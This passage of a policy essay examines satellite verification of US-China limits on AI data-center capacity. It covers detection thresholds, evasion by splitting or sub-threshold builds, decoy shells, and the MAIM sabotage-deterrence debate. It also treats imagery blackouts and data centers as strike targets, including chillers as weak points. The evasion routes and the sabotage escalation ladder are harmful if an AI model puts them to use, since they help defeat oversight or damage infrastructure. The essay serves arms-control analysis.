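| 1.54 GW | 95% | 2% | 74% | 16% |

The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse. Acting makes sense when:

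Chance of a breach > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed breach)

If missing a breach is four times as bad as a false alarm, the United States should act when the probability of a breach reaches 20%, which corresponds to an estimate of 0.8 GW. If a false alarm is 19 times as bad as missing a breach, it should wait until the probability reaches 95%. American and Chinese officials would probably disagree about how bad each error is, so they would want different thresholds even if they agreed on what every photograph showed.

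False alarms become more likely as the number of sites grows, because the promise depends on every site. If China had ten sites of 0.9 GW and the errors were independent, a threshold of 1.2 GW would produce at least one false alarm 77% of the time. Raising the threshold to 1.54 GW would reduce this to 19%.

Waiting for certainty also delays a response. The IT power of the world's largest site has doubled every ten months, and at that pace a site grows from 1 GW to the 95% mark of 1.54 GW in about six months. That delay is nearly as long as the shortest response time at which Gan's example agreement holds. Adding a second method that is equally accurate and has independent errors would lower the 95% mark to about 1.36 GW and save almost two months. Measuring the substation might work as the second method, but nobody has shown that it is as accurate as counting fans.

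### Building around the limit

A builder who knows the limit can stop just below it. China could build ten sites of 0.95 GW, or 9.5 GW in total, and the United States would still be bound by its promise. If the United States were cautious and acted only on estimates above 1.54 GW, China could also build a 1.3 GW site and escape notice about three times out of four. The practical limit would then be well above the written one.

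Splitting a site is just as easy, since a fast private cable can join the halves for training. The promise could count everything within 100 km as one site, but this would combine data centers owned by competing companies. A limit on national capacity would be harder to evade.

A state might also build empty shells to look stronger than it is. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data center with 1 GW of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networking. A complete building with power and cooling but no computers would therefore cost about $12 billion, and a decoy with dummy fans would presumably cost much less.

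Whether China benefits from this bluff depends on what the United States has promised. China would gain nothing from an empty 1.2 GW shell if building it released the United States from a promise of restraint. But if the United States had promised to stop building once China stopped, China could start building at five sites it never intended to finish and then offer to halt them. Jeffrey Lewis suspected something similar of China's missile silos at Yumen.

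The restrained side might also exaggerate. An American official or company that wanted to resume building would have a reason to treat the empty shell of a Chinese data center as a working one, or to cite a boast like Envision's claim of room for a million chips.

Analysts can avoid mistaking an empty shell for a working data center by waiting for signs that the computers are running, such as water vapor or melted snow around the fans. By then, though, the rival may already be training a model. The parties could link different responses to different stages. If one side lays a new foundation, the agreement might allow the other to prepare a site of its own. If the first site later shows signs of operation, the agreement might allow the other side to start using its own site.

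### Whether capacity is the right condition

Chinese sites would reach a 1 GW limit with less compute than American ones. A 1 GW site would hold about 480,000 H100 equivalents if it had the same ratio of compute to power as Huawei's Horinger campus in China, and about 1.2 million if it had the same ratio as Colossus 2 in the United States.

Even a perfect measure of compute would only roughly show who has the better models. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, but that its models are only about eight months ahead in capability. It cites an American industry estimate that Chinese companies would be about seven months further behind if they could not train their models on the outputs of American ones. A site far smaller than 1 GW is also enough to train a leading model.

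IFP would base the condition on the research companies do. It wants governments to identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm and to set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to shift chips and staff toward serving customers or making AI safer. IFP hopes that people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on such a rule, because those who expect slow progress would expect it never to apply. A threshold of this kind is more closely tied to the danger than one set in megawatts, but satellites couldn't show whether a company had crossed it.

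IFP proposes a contest to develop better evidence. Teams would run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. Until better evidence is available, capacity is a bad condition for a promise about what models can do, but a sensible one for a promise about construction, because each side can compare the other's buildings with its own.

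### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Threats can be conditional too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a government would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain total dominance or lose control of a superintelligent system. If every major power expects this, all should be deterred from attempting such a project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

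The sabotage would escalate in steps. A government would first spy, then secretly disrupt training runs, then openly attack data centers or their power plants with cyberweapons. After that it would turn to missiles, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance and to build data centers far from cities. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves customers. They compare this openness to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory.

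They also write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers. This is believable for a 1 GW site with visible cooling but doubtful for hidden sites near 10 MW.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is contentious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how much a country would have to gain from a successful nuclear first strike to make the attempt worthwhile:

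Minimum gain = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the upfront cost. If D is 100 and I is 1, the minimum gain is about 12 when π is 90%, but 910 when π is 10%. Missiles that can survive an attack therefore make striking first much less attractive. The paper argues that a race to human-level AI has no equivalent to such missiles, because the winner would be so dominant that the loser could not retaliate.

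Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM relies on sabotage before the rival succeeds rather than retaliation afterward, so it doesn't require weapons that survive a defeat. This answers the objection, but it means the scheme depends on detecting the rival's project in time.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can do this. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that chips and data centers are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms can matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. A breakthrough could also happen too fast for intelligence agencies to keep up, or be spread across many laboratories.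 The spying needed to follow a rival's progress could also help steal its methods, which would increase tensions.

Arnold considers how American officials might overestimate or underestimate China's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the officials might mistake this for a race toward superintelligence and order an attack. If they missed a new model design, China might win the race before they reacted. A state that feared sabotage would also try to look weaker than it was. Each side might then strike early because it expected the other to do the same.

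Others share these doubts. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposed red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage would stop a project. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point challenges the assumption that great powers would recognize when a rival was close to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think inspections and regular talks would reduce the danger, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept them. They name one red line, a large group of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement, and say that by most forecasts this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that red lines can be vague, since the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would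 bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

They are right that banning talk of sabotage would not make rivals easier to observe, but vagueness is more useful in a threat than in a promise. A rival that doesn't know exactly what would trigger a threat may stay well short of it, whereas a country that has promised restraint needs to know when its promise ends. Their red line is also a use of the chips, which can't be seen from outside.

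A mistake would do far more harm under MAIM than under a conditional promise, because the United States could halt construction it had wrongly resumed but could not undo an attack on a Chinese power plant. If it demanded 99% confidence before acting on a 1 GW limit, it would need an estimate of about 1.84 GW, and even that would show only the size of the site, not whether anyone was using it to seek dominance.

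### Who controls the images

Private researchers get most of their sharp images from a few Western companies. Epoch AI orders them mainly through the reseller SkyWatch, from vendors such as the American company Vantor and the European company Airbus. The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026 showed that this supply can stop quickly.

The American company Planet Labs has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the world's land once a day. On March 6, it began to delay new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). The following week it extended the delay to two weeks. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Vantor was also delaying or blocking images of the Middle East. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet said on April 4 it would withhold images of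 the region indefinitely because the American government had asked all satellite image providers to do so. Planet had resumed supplying these images by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

The restricted area included the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna is building its Ajman data center and OpenAI's Stargate program plans a much larger campus. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites were still available, but they are too coarse for estimating a site's power.

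American law requires satellite operators to hold a federal license, and its terms allow the government to order them to withhold images for national security. According to CJR, the government has never formally done so. In October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in detail. Since 2020, the rules have required any restriction to cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary.

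China could hardly accept a trigger that depended on satellite images from American companies, because the United States could cut off the images just as it resumed building. The United States would have similar doubts about Chinese suppliers. On May 8 it imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for providing satellite images to Iran.

Both governments have their own satellites, so each could monitor the other. Persuading anyone else would be harder. A government that said its secret images showed a 1.2 GW site would be asking its rival, its allies and its own public to trust it just when it wanted to get out of a promise.

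Reporters at the Washington Post found a partial solution during the war. Iran had released images of damage to American bases, and the reporters had no recent Planet images to check them against. They compared the Iranian images with older Planet images and low-resolution European ones, and concluded that the Iranian images were probably genuine. They also found ten damaged structures that the Iranian images didn't show. A data center monitor could check a hostile supplier's images the same way, but genuine images can still be selective.

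A joint or neutral body could do this routinely. It could buy images of each site from a Western and a Chinese company, compare them with free European images, and apply a formula that both governments had already approved. It would be useful mainly because it would take the decision away from governments that want a particular answer. In an ambiguous case, it could report a probability, and the agreed threshold would determine whether the promise still applied.

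Such a body would still need suppliers that neither government could block. Common Space, a nonprofit, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid workers, but it has not yet raised the money or found a host country outside American control. The Open Skies Treaty is a discouraging precedent because the United States left it in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

### The risks of publishing

The same war turned data centers into targets. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)). Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and linked it to the support such centers give the American military. According to Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in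 UAE, Bahrain* (2026), these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in a war.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that an attacker can shut down a whole site by destroying some of its chillers, without hitting the computers. A published diagram that helps outsiders estimate a site's power could therefore also help an attacker choose targets.

For a state like Iran, public databases probably add little. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from American companies, and Iran had other sources. Smaller groups without satellites might benefit more from the databases. Delaying publication by two weeks may give troops or ships time to move, but it would not help much with data centers, which stay in place.

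The strikes may also make data centers harder to monitor. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, suggested that sites in the Middle East might need missile defenses. Owners might also put walls around their chillers or roofs over them, and because they would now have a legitimate reason to do so, outsiders could not easily tell whether they were protecting the equipment or hiding it. Under MAIM, a rival might regard the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers.

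Publicity can encourage secrecy even without an attack. Huawei advertised its Horinger campus, but it might stop announcing buildings if foreign analysts kept using the announcements to show how far behind it was. Companies that hide their cooling or avoid publicity face higher costs or lose customers, so some would probably remain visible. But a government could order them to stop publicizing their sites.

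Despite these risks, public estimates can correct false beliefs about a rival's lead. This matters because, as Patell and Guest argue, a government may take extreme action against an imagined threat. They cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. American officials could similarly overestimate China if nobody published figures to compare with boasts like Envision's.

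Accurate figures might calm Americans who fear that China is about to overtake them, but they would also confirm to China that it has far less compute. Patell and Guest's argument implies that China's reaction would depend partly on what it thought the United States would do with its lead, which counting chillers can't show.

Publishers could still reduce the danger by releasing each site's estimated power and construction dates and giving the detailed equipment layouts only to governments or a joint body. But sharp photographs of data centers are for sale to anyone, so this would mainly hinder attackers who lack the money to buy them or the skill to interpret them.
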